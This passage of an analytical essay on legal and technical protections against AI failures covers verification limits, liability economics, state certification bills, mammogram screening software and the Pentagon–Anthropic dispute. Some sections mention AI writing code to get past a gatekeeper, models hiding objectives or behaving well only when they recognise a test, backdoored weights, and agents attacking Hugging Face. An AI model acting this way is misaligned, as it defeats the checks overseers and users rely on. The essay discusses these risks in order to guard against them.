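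The proposal's supporters have not claimed that such guarantees are available today. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, also helped plan the conference that produced *The Singapore Consensus*. That paper states that the science of trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks" and treats verification as one of several layers of protection, alongside risk assessment and monitoring after release.

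### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some limits would remain even with perfect tools. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which ones may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action, such as unlocking a vault. The gatekeeper may approve a program only with evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

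Because this gatekeeper never approves an unsafe program, it must fail to approve some safe ones. Suppose a new program runs any program M and unlocks the vault if M ever finishes. The new program is safe exactly when M runs forever. If the gatekeeper could find evidence for every safe program, anyone could work out whether M ever finishes by running M while searching for evidence that the new program is safe, until either M finished or the evidence turned up. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

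A gatekeeper can eventually confirm any violation of this rule by running the program and watching it. It cannot do this for two other rules, that a program's output never depends on a secret and that a program eventually answers every request. A program that has not answered yet might be stuck or just slow.

A time limit makes it possible to check how any program will behave, but checking is still difficult. If programs can run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in a sealed environment for that long and see what happens. No method that is always right can be much faster on every program, because a program could compute the gatekeeper's verdict on itself within the hour and then do the opposite.

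The theorem rules out any single method that certifies every safe program and no unsafe one, but it is still possible to certify particular programs, or even every program of a suitably simple kind. The Linux operating system, for example, accepts small extensions to its core only if it can prove them safe, and their authors rewrite the harmless ones that it rejects. The clinic could do the same with an agent's programs, since it needs only enough approved programs to get its work done.

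The theorem also does not apply to networks like those in ACAS Xu, which perform a fixed number of steps and then stop. Verifying such a network can take far too long, but it is always possible in principle.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million short random programs to see how often the problem arises in practice. Among those the tests could classify, only 1.6% were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every one. Most hard cases are programs designed to defeat the check. These results therefore offer little reassurance if the AI writing the programs might be trying to get past the gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper can then reject any program it cannot prove safe.

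Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a broader limit, that no fixed verifier can certify all the cases that comply with a policy once their Kolmogorov complexity passes some threshold. The Kolmogorov complexity of a case is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The proof shows only that, beyond the threshold, a verifier cannot prove the combined statement that a case complies with the policy and has complexity above a given number. But Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that proving high complexity is impossible by itself, and the clinic does not need to prove it. If the policy is that every dose in a letter must match the patient's record, a simple program can check any letter, however complex.

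Hasan still gives sound practical advice, which is to attach evidence to each output instead of trying to certify everything a system might do. The clinic could hold back any letter whose medicines, doses and allergies did not match the record, and it could have someone prove that the checking program works. Neither step would require understanding the model. The check would catch the 50 milligrams that should have been 5, but it would pass a letter that copied an error already in the record.

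## When one protection can replace another

One protection can replace another only where both address the same failure. A program that checks the doses in each letter against the patient's record reduces the need for a lawsuit over a wrong dose, but it doesn't help if the provider withdraws the model. The table shows the most that each protection can normally do for whoever suffers each failure. "Prevents" means it can stop the failure, "compensates" means it can make someone pay afterwards, and "helps prove" means it supplies evidence.

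| Failure | Contract | Tort | Self-hosting | Proof of which model ran | Proof of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Compensates | Compensates | Prevents | Prevents | Does nothing |
| Exposed data | Compensates | Compensates | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Changed or withdrawn service | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents | Helps prove | Does nothing |
| Costly error | Does nothing | Compensates | Does nothing | Helps prove | Prevents |
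| Harm to outsiders | Does nothing | Compensates | Does nothing | Helps prove | Prevents |
| Uncompensable harm | Does nothing | Compensates | Does nothing | Helps prove | Does nothing |

Contract law offers no remedy for a costly error because providers' standard terms disclaim accuracy. Tort law offers more, but mainly to people who never accepted those terms, such as the clinic's patient, because the terms usually limit the clinic's negligence claims too. If a provider supplies the wrong model, tort law helps only if the provider did so deliberately, which could be fraud. When money cannot make up for a harm, tort damages cover only a fraction of what victims lost.

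Proof of which model ran prevents data exposure only if it comes from attested hardware. Proof of behavior can stop an agent from emailing a record to a stranger, but it cannot stop the host's engineer from reading the record. It also prevents only what someone has specified. A specification might rule out a wrong dose or a dangerous command to a power station, but nobody can yet write one that rules out every way a general model might help someone design a virus.

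Self-hosting and attested hardware are close substitutes in the first two rows, so a clinic that already has one gains little there by adding the other. In the third row, only a specially negotiated contract might replace self-hosting.

Courts act on contract and tort claims only after something has gone wrong, so liability does not directly prevent harm, but the threat of having to pay can sometimes deter it.

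### Detection and penalties

Suppose a provider can gain G by secretly sending a customer's requests to a cheaper model. The customer catches it with probability q, and the provider then pays a penalty P. On average, cheating earns the provider

G − qP

The provider therefore stays honest if qP is greater than G.

Suppose a provider would gain $10,000 by cheating, and the contract caps its liability at $60,000. If the customer has a 10% chance of catching the provider, the expected penalty is at most $6,000, so cheating pays. If random checks raise that chance to 95%, the expected penalty can reach $57,000, which would make cheating unprofitable.

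| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $10,000 gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | No penalty is enough |
| 5% | More than $200,000 |
| 10% | More than $100,000 |
| 20% | More than $50,000 |
| 50% | More than $20,000 |
| 95% | More than $10,526 |

Better checks and larger penalties can therefore replace each other over a wide range. A large company might negotiate a higher liability cap and check less often. The clinic cannot negotiate the cap, but it can run a few hundred checks a year. Neither works without the other, because even a perfect check does not deter a provider that loses nothing when caught.

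The cap is only a ceiling on damages. If the customer can prove a loss of only $10,000, a 95% chance of detection makes the expected penalty $9,500, which is slightly too low. The provider might also lose the customer's future business, which counts as part of P and could easily make up the difference.

False accusations make penalties a poorer replacement for good checks. If the check wrongly accuses an honest provider with probability e, honesty costs the provider eP on average, so the condition becomes

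(q − e)P > G

Suppose q is 20% and e is 10%. A $60,000 penalty then fails to deter a provider from pursuing the $10,000 gain, even though qP is $12,000. A penalty above $100,000 would work, but an honest provider would expect to pay over $10,000 for violations it had not committed. It would probably raise its prices or stop offering the guarantee.

Checks also protect customers who don't make them. If a provider cheats 1,000 customers and each has an independent 1% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%. The others can then bring their own claims if the evidence applies to them. But each customer would like someone else to pay for the checks, so a trade association or regulator may have to organize them.

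### Signed logs as evidence

Proof of which model ran is also useful after an accident. Suppose one company's model summarizes the patient's record, another company's model shortens the summary, and the clinic's own software fits it onto a page. The warning about drowsiness disappears at one of these steps, and the cyclist gets hurt. If each party is equally likely to be responsible, she cannot show that any one of them probably was. A signed log of each step's input and output would show where the warning was lost.

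The log can hold a cryptographic commitment to each text, so it need not contain the patient's record. The clinic keeps the texts, and a court can later check them against the commitments to see whether the clinic has altered them.

Agents make it harder to trace responsibility. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave an innocent instruction, the developer built a general tool, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map how the people, companies and AI systems interacted, then examine the system's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of human intent, foresight and care.

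A log would supply many of the facts for such a map, but a court would still have to decide whether anyone had been careless. The log could also clear a company that had done its part properly. But a company that expects the log to count against it has a reason not to keep one. Europe's new product liability rules help when a manufacturer withholds evidence, but a clinic would be safer if its contract required the provider to send a signed copy of the log with each answer.

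### Why a firm would pay for verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result, because checking depends on human time. Some tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm that uses unchecked agents for these tasks keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the risk. The paper recommends liability rules that make firms pay for rare but very large losses.

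A simpler calculation shows how liability creates demand for verification. Let h be the chance that a task causes harm, L the loss to outsiders, and k the cost of a check that catches every error. Checking benefits society if hL is greater than k. The firm pays for the harm only with probability q, so it checks only if

qhL > k

If h is 2% and L is $50,000, the expected harm is $1,000 per task, so a $600 check is worthwhile for society. But if victims win one time in four (q = 25%), the firm expects to pay only $250, so it skips the check. It would buy the check if victims won more than 60% of the time or if the check cost less than $250. Cheaper verification can therefore replace stronger liability, but if q is zero, liability gives the firm no reason to buy a check at any price. Its customers might still demand one, and an insurer might require one as a condition of cover.

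If the check costs $3,000, it isn't worth buying to avoid $1,000 of expected harm. Full liability still matters, because the firm will then do the task only if the benefit exceeds $1,000.

Using AI to check AI would reduce the cost of checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence because the systems may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 2% of tasks and a second model is expected to miss 10% of those mistakes, leaving undetected mistakes in 0.2% of tasks. If the second model actually misses 60% because it learned from similar data, the figure is 1.2%, six times as high. A firm that has to pay for undetected mistakes has a reason to measure how often the second model misses them.

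Skilled human reviewers may also become scarcer, because junior staff often learn to recognize mistakes by doing the routine work that firms automate first. Stronger liability cannot quickly produce experienced reviewers, so at first it may mostly raise their wages or lead firms to use fewer AI agents.

### Control for the clinic, one defendant fewer for the cyclist

Self-hosting can make contractual promises unnecessary for the clinic but leave the cyclist worse off. Suppose her injuries cost $2 million and the clinic can pay $500,000. If the clinic rents its model from a provider, she might have a 10% chance of proving that the provider was careless and collecting the other $1.5 million. That chance is worth $150,000 on average, and she loses it if the clinic instead self-hosts a model from a developer she cannot effectively sue.

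California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. According to EPIC, a privacy organization, it covers businesses that modified or used the system as well as its developer. A self-hosting clinic therefore cannot blame the model, but the law does not give the clinic more money to pay the cyclist. Requiring self-hosters in risky fields to carry enough insurance would do more for people like her.

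### Liability with a minimum standard

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson showed in 1990 that a safety rule can correct negligence liability when a firm does not know how much care a court will demand, even if the rule requires less than the ideal amount of care.

The earlier example, in which spending x thousand dollars on care leaves a 1/(1 + x) chance of a $10 million harm and ideal care costs $99,000, shows how this can happen. Suppose the developer thinks a court has a 40% chance of demanding all $99,000 and would otherwise accept $30,000, and that victims of careless developers win 40% of the time. The developer does best by spending $39,000 on care. It then expects to pay $40,000 in damages, so its total expected cost is $79,000, less than the $99,000 it would have to spend to be sure of owing nothing. The chance of harm is 2.5%, instead of the ideal 1%.

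Now suppose the government requires at least $80,000 of care. A developer that spends exactly $80,000 still expects to pay nearly $20,000 in damages, so its total cost is slightly over $99,000. It is better off spending the full $99,000 on care. Liability alone would have produced $39,000 of care and the rule alone $80,000, but together they produce the ideal amount.

Regulators are unlikely to know the ideal level of care for a new AI model, but a rule that is somewhat too lenient can still work as long as developers remain liable.

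### Trading liability for certification

Some bills would instead have excused developers from liability if they met a standard. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would originally have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a complete defense except against claims of intentional misconduct.

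The defense also covered deployers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. Fathom, a nonprofit that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill.

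The case for such a trade is strongest when liability is weak. The table uses the earlier example of a $10 million harm, where liability is strict and victims win one time in four. It leaves out the certifier's fee.

| Arrangement | Developer's care | Chance of harm | Care plus expected loss | Victim's average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $49,000 | 2% | $249,000 | $2.5 million |
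| Immunity, with a certifier that requires $60,000 of care | $60,000 | 1.6% | $224,000 | Nothing |
| Immunity, with a certifier that requires $20,000 of care | $20,000 | 4.8% | $496,000 | Nothing |
| Liability, with a certifier that requires $60,000 of care | $60,000 | 1.6% | $224,000 | $2.5 million |

Strict certification can make the public safer than weak liability does, even though victims lose their claims. Keeping liability alongside certification provides the same safety and preserves those claims. But certification under SB 813 was voluntary, and developers might not seek it if they got nothing in return. Sen. Jerry McNerney presented the legal protection as available to developers that chose to meet the standards.

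Supporters of the bill also argued that independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. Immunity might encourage some developers to investigate risks and share what they learn, since the results could no longer help victims sue. But a certified developer would also have less to gain from finding a danger. Whether it investigated risks would depend on what the certifier required.

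The Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted a "check-the-box" approach, in which developers would do little more than the certificate required. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and deployers would have a reason not to examine the models they used. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, added that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care. This is a strong reply because the courts' approach rewards good certification and still lets them recognize a bad certificate.

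In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the complete defense with a much smaller concession to developers, a rebuttable presumption that a certified model's developer had taken due care. Victims already have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so the presumption would have mattered most where a court might otherwise infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction.

Even that concession disappeared from the 2026 versions, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) records a complaint from TechNet, a technology industry group, that the revised bill "lacks clear incentives". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers no immunity in return for being assessed, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial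 Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a voluntary framework for independent assessments.

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws could be a first step towards audits that are required or expected.

Illinois considered a more generous trade in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

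To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report on its tests. The developer wrote its own protocol and could redact trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting certain European safety requirements or letting a US federal agency evaluate its models. The protection covered harm the developer caused through carelessness, but not harm it caused intentionally or recklessly.

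The threshold would have had the strange result that if a model acting on its own carelessly injured 99 people, all of them could have sued, but if it injured 100, none could have recovered from a developer that met the conditions. The shield would also have removed the incentive to prevent the largest disasters that liability still provides. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, a precaution reduced the developer's expected liability by $20 million a year, so without the shield the developer would buy it for $10 million. With the shield, liability would give the developer no reason to buy it.

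*Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI argued that the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use AI. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because a developer would get almost complete protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

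By May 2026, OpenAI had changed its position. In written testimony quoted in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability protection. OpenAI said it had supported the bill for other reasons and had stayed silent on that provision. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, after repeated deadline extensions.

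OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require such audits, which begin in 2028. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to verify that developers follow their published safety frameworks.

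Illinois's audits address part of the worry about paper compliance, since an outside auditor will check whether the developer followed its own framework. But a developer can follow a weak framework. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, points out that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that victims cannot sue for a breach. Victims would still have to rely on ordinary tort claims.

Even a diligent certifier can verify only what its tests can reveal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that tests can show that a model has a certain ability or measure its bias. But tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. If legislators offer immunity for certification, they should at least limit it to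 failures the certifier could have detected.

### Failures that defeat several protections

Having several protections is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. If three protections each miss 10% of dangerous errors independently, 0.1% of errors get past all three. But if 2% of errors have a common cause that defeats all three, about 2.1% get past them, which is 21 times as many.

A wrong specification can have this effect. Suppose the clinic's specification requires every letter to list the patient's medicines and doses correctly, but nobody thinks to include warnings about driving. The checking program passes the letter that leads to the cyclist's injury, a signed log correctly records that the promised model wrote it, and self-hosting makes no difference. The proof might even help the clinic in court as evidence that it took care. The cyclist's lawyer would have to persuade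 the court that reasonable people would have included the warning.

Neither self-hosting nor proof of which model ran protects against a backdoor in the original weights. A separate check of the output might catch a harmful answer caused by the backdoor, but only if the check's specification covers that kind of harm.

Inspecting the model's internal values may eventually help detect hidden behavior. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors applied to those values caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But independent auditors usually lack the access needed to run such detectors. If only 1 answer in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of the alarms would also be false, and someone would have to investigate every alarm.

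Some errors can't be noticed in any single case. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to advise 100,000 patients, and its slightly poor advice raises each patient's stroke risk from 2% to 2.1%. The model causes about 100 extra strokes. But for any one patient who has a stroke, the chance that the model caused it is less than 5%, so nobody can prove that it probably did. In the formula, q is close to zero, and no realistic penalty makes up for that. The logs would show which model gave the advice but not that the advice was harmful.

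Comparing the group with a similar one that does not use the model would not reliably reveal the error either. The first group would have roughly 2,100 strokes and the second 2,000, and chance alone produces a gap that large about one time in nine. With ten times as many patients in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of the same proportion. Finding the error would therefore require records from many hospitals, and no single hospital or patient has much reason to pay for collecting them.

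## Choosing a mix for narrow tools and for frontier models

The extra strokes go unnoticed because nobody can tell which patients the model harmed. Errors in breast cancer screening are easier to find. A tumor the software misses usually becomes apparent within a few years, and the hospital can then check whether it was visible on the old scan.

Five features, including the ability to measure errors, largely determine which protections are worth having. The table compares a tool that reads mammograms with a frontier agent that can read its user's email, spend money and run programs.

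| Feature | Mammogram reader | Agent with wide permissions | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can specify the task | Yes, as finding the women who have cancer | Only small parts of it | Regulatory approval, proofs and useful warranties |
| Whether anyone can measure the errors | Yes, though some take years to appear | Only the errors that someone notices | Lawsuits, insurance premiums and audits |
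| How large the worst harm is | Thousands of missed cancers | Possibly more than anyone could pay for | Whether the threat of damages is enough |
| Who bears the harm | Patients | The user and strangers | Whether a contract can help |
| Whether the user can download a comparable model | Sometimes, or the maker can install its own in the hospital | For some tasks | Whether self-hosting is practical |

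One feature can outweigh the rest. Nobody can specify what makes a birthday poem good, but a bad one does so little harm that a refund is enough protection. The rules for a valve in a chemical plant are easy to write down, and a mistake could kill hundreds of people, so a proof that the controller meets them may be worth millions of dollars.

### A tool that reads mammograms

European screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI compared this with a method that used software called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sorted the scans by risk, sent the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists read them. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods.

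Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The table's detection rates come from a review, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the last row follows from the other two.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
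| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | About 1.6 | About 1.8 |

False alarms did not increase, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but the difference is not statistically significant. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 cancers instead of 94, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. But the trial's aim was to show that the AI method was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and it did.

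The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is significant, but the share would still have risen to about 78% if the software had found the same extra tumors and prevented none of the cancers between screenings. Some of those extra tumors might never have harmed anyone. The review gives a more optimistic interpretation, that most of them were worth finding early because they were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

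The results also come from only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an approved mammogram reader. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. In the Swedish trial, only scans with the top score went to two radiologists. Under that rule, the update would reduce the number of these cancers seen by only one radiologist from 129 per 1,000 to 65, but another update could just as easily increase it.

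A hospital can test an update itself on old scans, because it knows which of the women turned out to have cancer. With 1,000 known cancers, it can measure the share that get the top score to within about two percentage points. That is precise enough for the hospital to catch a fall from 87% to 80% before using the new version on patients.

A sensible mix for the hospital would look like this:

| Failure | Main protection | Second protection |
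|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The hospital runs the approved version itself and checks the file's hash | A contract that names the version |
| Exposed data | Scans stay on the hospital's computers | The hospital's legal duty to protect records |
| Changed or withdrawn service | A contractual right to keep the old version until the new one passes the hospital's test | Enough radiologists to go back to two readers |
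| Costly error | Approval by a medical regulator, and a radiologist who reads every scan | The maker's product liability |
| Harm to outsiders | The hospital's liability for careless treatment | The maker's product liability |
| Uncompensable harm | Shared records that expose a bad version early | Insurance that the law requires the maker to carry |

Few hospitals can run a trial with 106,000 women, but a regulator can withhold approval to sell the software until its maker produces good evidence. Transpara has approval in both the United States and Europe. Makers of devices that pass the most demanding US federal review are largely immune from state-law claims about the devices' design. Most AI image readers go through a lighter process that leaves those claims open, so patients benefit from the review and can still sue.

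The hospital's own liability covers how staff use the software, which the regulator cannot see. A woman whose tumor was visible on a low-scoring scan could argue that a second radiologist would have found it. The hospital would reply that, in a large trial, its method found more cancers than two radiologists did. The court would then have much better evidence for deciding what reasonable care was than it would have for a general-purpose model. The scan, the score and the radiologist's name would be on file, so the error would be easy to trace.

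A woman in a public screening program may have no contract with the hospital or the maker, but tort law still protects her because a hospital owes its patients a duty of care regardless.

Even a narrow tool can do more harm than its maker can pay for if enough hospitals use it. If a faulty update caused one extra missed cancer per 1,000 women in a program that screens 2 million, 2,000 women would have a claim. At $500,000 each, they would be owed $1 billion, which could bankrupt a small software company. This is why the last row of the table matters, although testing updates on old scans should make such a failure unlikely.

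Formal proof has little to add here, because nobody can write a formula for what a tumor looks like.

### A general model in a narrow job

The clinic's letter-writing model falls between the two. It may be a frontier model, but the clinic can narrow its job by not letting it send anything. The worst it can then do is write a bad letter that a doctor fails to catch.

If a provider offers a strong model on attested hardware, the clinic's best mix is probably to rent it and add a program that checks every medicine, dose and allergy against the patient's record. That would cost far less than a large server of its own. A doctor should still read each letter, because the program cannot detect a missing warning about driving. The clinic also needs malpractice insurance that does not exclude AI, since the provider will pay almost nothing for a wrong dose under its contract.

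### An agent with wide permissions

An agent's job is hard to specify because the same action can be right or wrong depending on facts outside the computer. Sending $9,000 to a stranger is right if the user is buying a car, but a serious mistake if the seller is a fraud. An agent with 20 tools can also call them in about 10 trillion different ten-step sequences (20¹⁰), before counting what it writes at each step. A rule about a single action, such as a spending limit, is easy to write and enforce. But an agent can obey every such rule and still make a mistake, such as cancelling a hotel booking that looks like a duplicate but is for the user's mother.

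Tests give weaker assurance too. If an agent completes 10,000 varied tasks without doing harm, we can be 95% confident that it does harm in less than 0.03% of such tasks. At that rate, an agent that does 100 million such tasks a year could still do harm in up to 30,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if it suspects it is being tested. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous habit, and a test reveals the habit 90% of the time when the model does not recognize the test. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of having the habit. If models recognize the test nine times in ten and behave well whenever they do, a model that passes has about a 9% chance, barely below the 10% chance before the test. Mammogram software does not have this problem, because it processes a trial scan exactly as it processes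 any other.

Users of such an agent therefore have to rely more on limiting what it can do. The right mix for the first four failures depends on who the user is.

| Failure | Consumer | Business | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Random checks by a consumer group or regulator | Random checks, backed by a contractual penalty | Its own copy of the model, checked against a hash |
| Exposed data | A service on attested hardware that stores nothing | The same, or self-hosting for the most sensitive work | Its own secure computers |
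| Changed or withdrawn service | An account with a second provider | A second provider, tested in advance | A copy that the provider cannot alter, and a second supplier |
| Costly error | A small separate account for the agent to spend from | Limits on permissions, insurance and a negotiated liability cap | Limits on permissions, its own tests and human approval of grave decisions |

A consumer cannot negotiate with a provider or run the strongest models at home, but she can give the agent an account with $500 in it and keep her savings elsewhere. She can then lose at most $500 to bad payments, regardless of the provider's terms.

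A business has more to protect and more ways to protect it. For example, a manager can approve every payment above $5,000. If the business's agent pays 10,000 invoices a year and 300 of them exceed that amount, the manager reviews just over one each working day, and no payment the agent makes alone can cost the business more than $5,000. Small wrong payments could still add up, so the business also needs a daily limit and a log.

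A government can afford almost any protection and can usually insist on its own terms. The US military still ended up in court with the provider of a frontier model, even though it had its own copy of the model, tested every version and had other suppliers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In 2025, the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, started using a version made for national security work. Anthropic's terms for this version allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This history appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

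In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could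 do business with it.

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, including a fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because disputes under each law go to a different court. It won the first case on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to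 Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to, although the judges disagreed about the government's motives.

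Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, not at a supplier that openly enforces its terms, and she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint for contractors generally.

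On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November, so the second designation still stands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably rehear the case because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

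### Is a provider's power over its model a risk?

Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has deployed it. The copy does not change by itself, and the military tests each new model before using it. In this respect the military already had the main benefit of self-hosting, so part of its argument about the service being changed or withdrawn is factually wrong.

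The appeals court relied on a different kind of power. Anthropic trains each new version and decides how it will behave, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military does depend on new versions, since a copy from two years ago may be perfectly secure but much too weak. New versions can also contain limits the customer does not want. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The department can test for such refusals, but no set of tests covers every request that might come up in a war.

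But every developer has this power. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and a supplier that accepted the "all lawful uses" clause would still train the next version. The clause gives the military a claim if the supplier interferes, but does not prevent it from interfering. Having a second supplier protects the military better, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to call the company a security threat.

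The military has a strong argument about who should make the decision. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how they fight a war. But the government can still buy elsewhere when a supplier declines to sell for a particular purpose, so the supplier has a veto only while its product has no substitute.

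The two limits would have protected outsiders, such as Americans under surveillance, but not very reliably, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. This reverses the usual problem, in which customers cannot check a provider's promises. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. Even if the penalty for a forbidden use were that large, a 1% chance of the use coming to light would reduce the expected penalty to $2 million. A law against the forbidden use, enforced by inspectors with access to classified systems, would protect outsiders better than a contract they cannot read.

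### Rules made in advance

Outsiders cannot protect themselves from an agent by choosing a better contract, and they may be worse off when the user self-hosts the agent, because the provider can no longer monitor it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were already running on their developer's own computers.

Outsiders therefore need liability backed by enough money, and rules that take effect before anyone is hurt. Requiring insurance from anyone who deploys an agent with wide permissions would help with ordinary accidents, much as it does with cars. For harms that no insurer could pay for, protection has to come mainly from those rules.

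California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first American law of this kind. Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, carrying out a serious cyberattack on its own, or escaping human control. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using models inside the company (WSGR Data Advisor, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). The law protects employees who report certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

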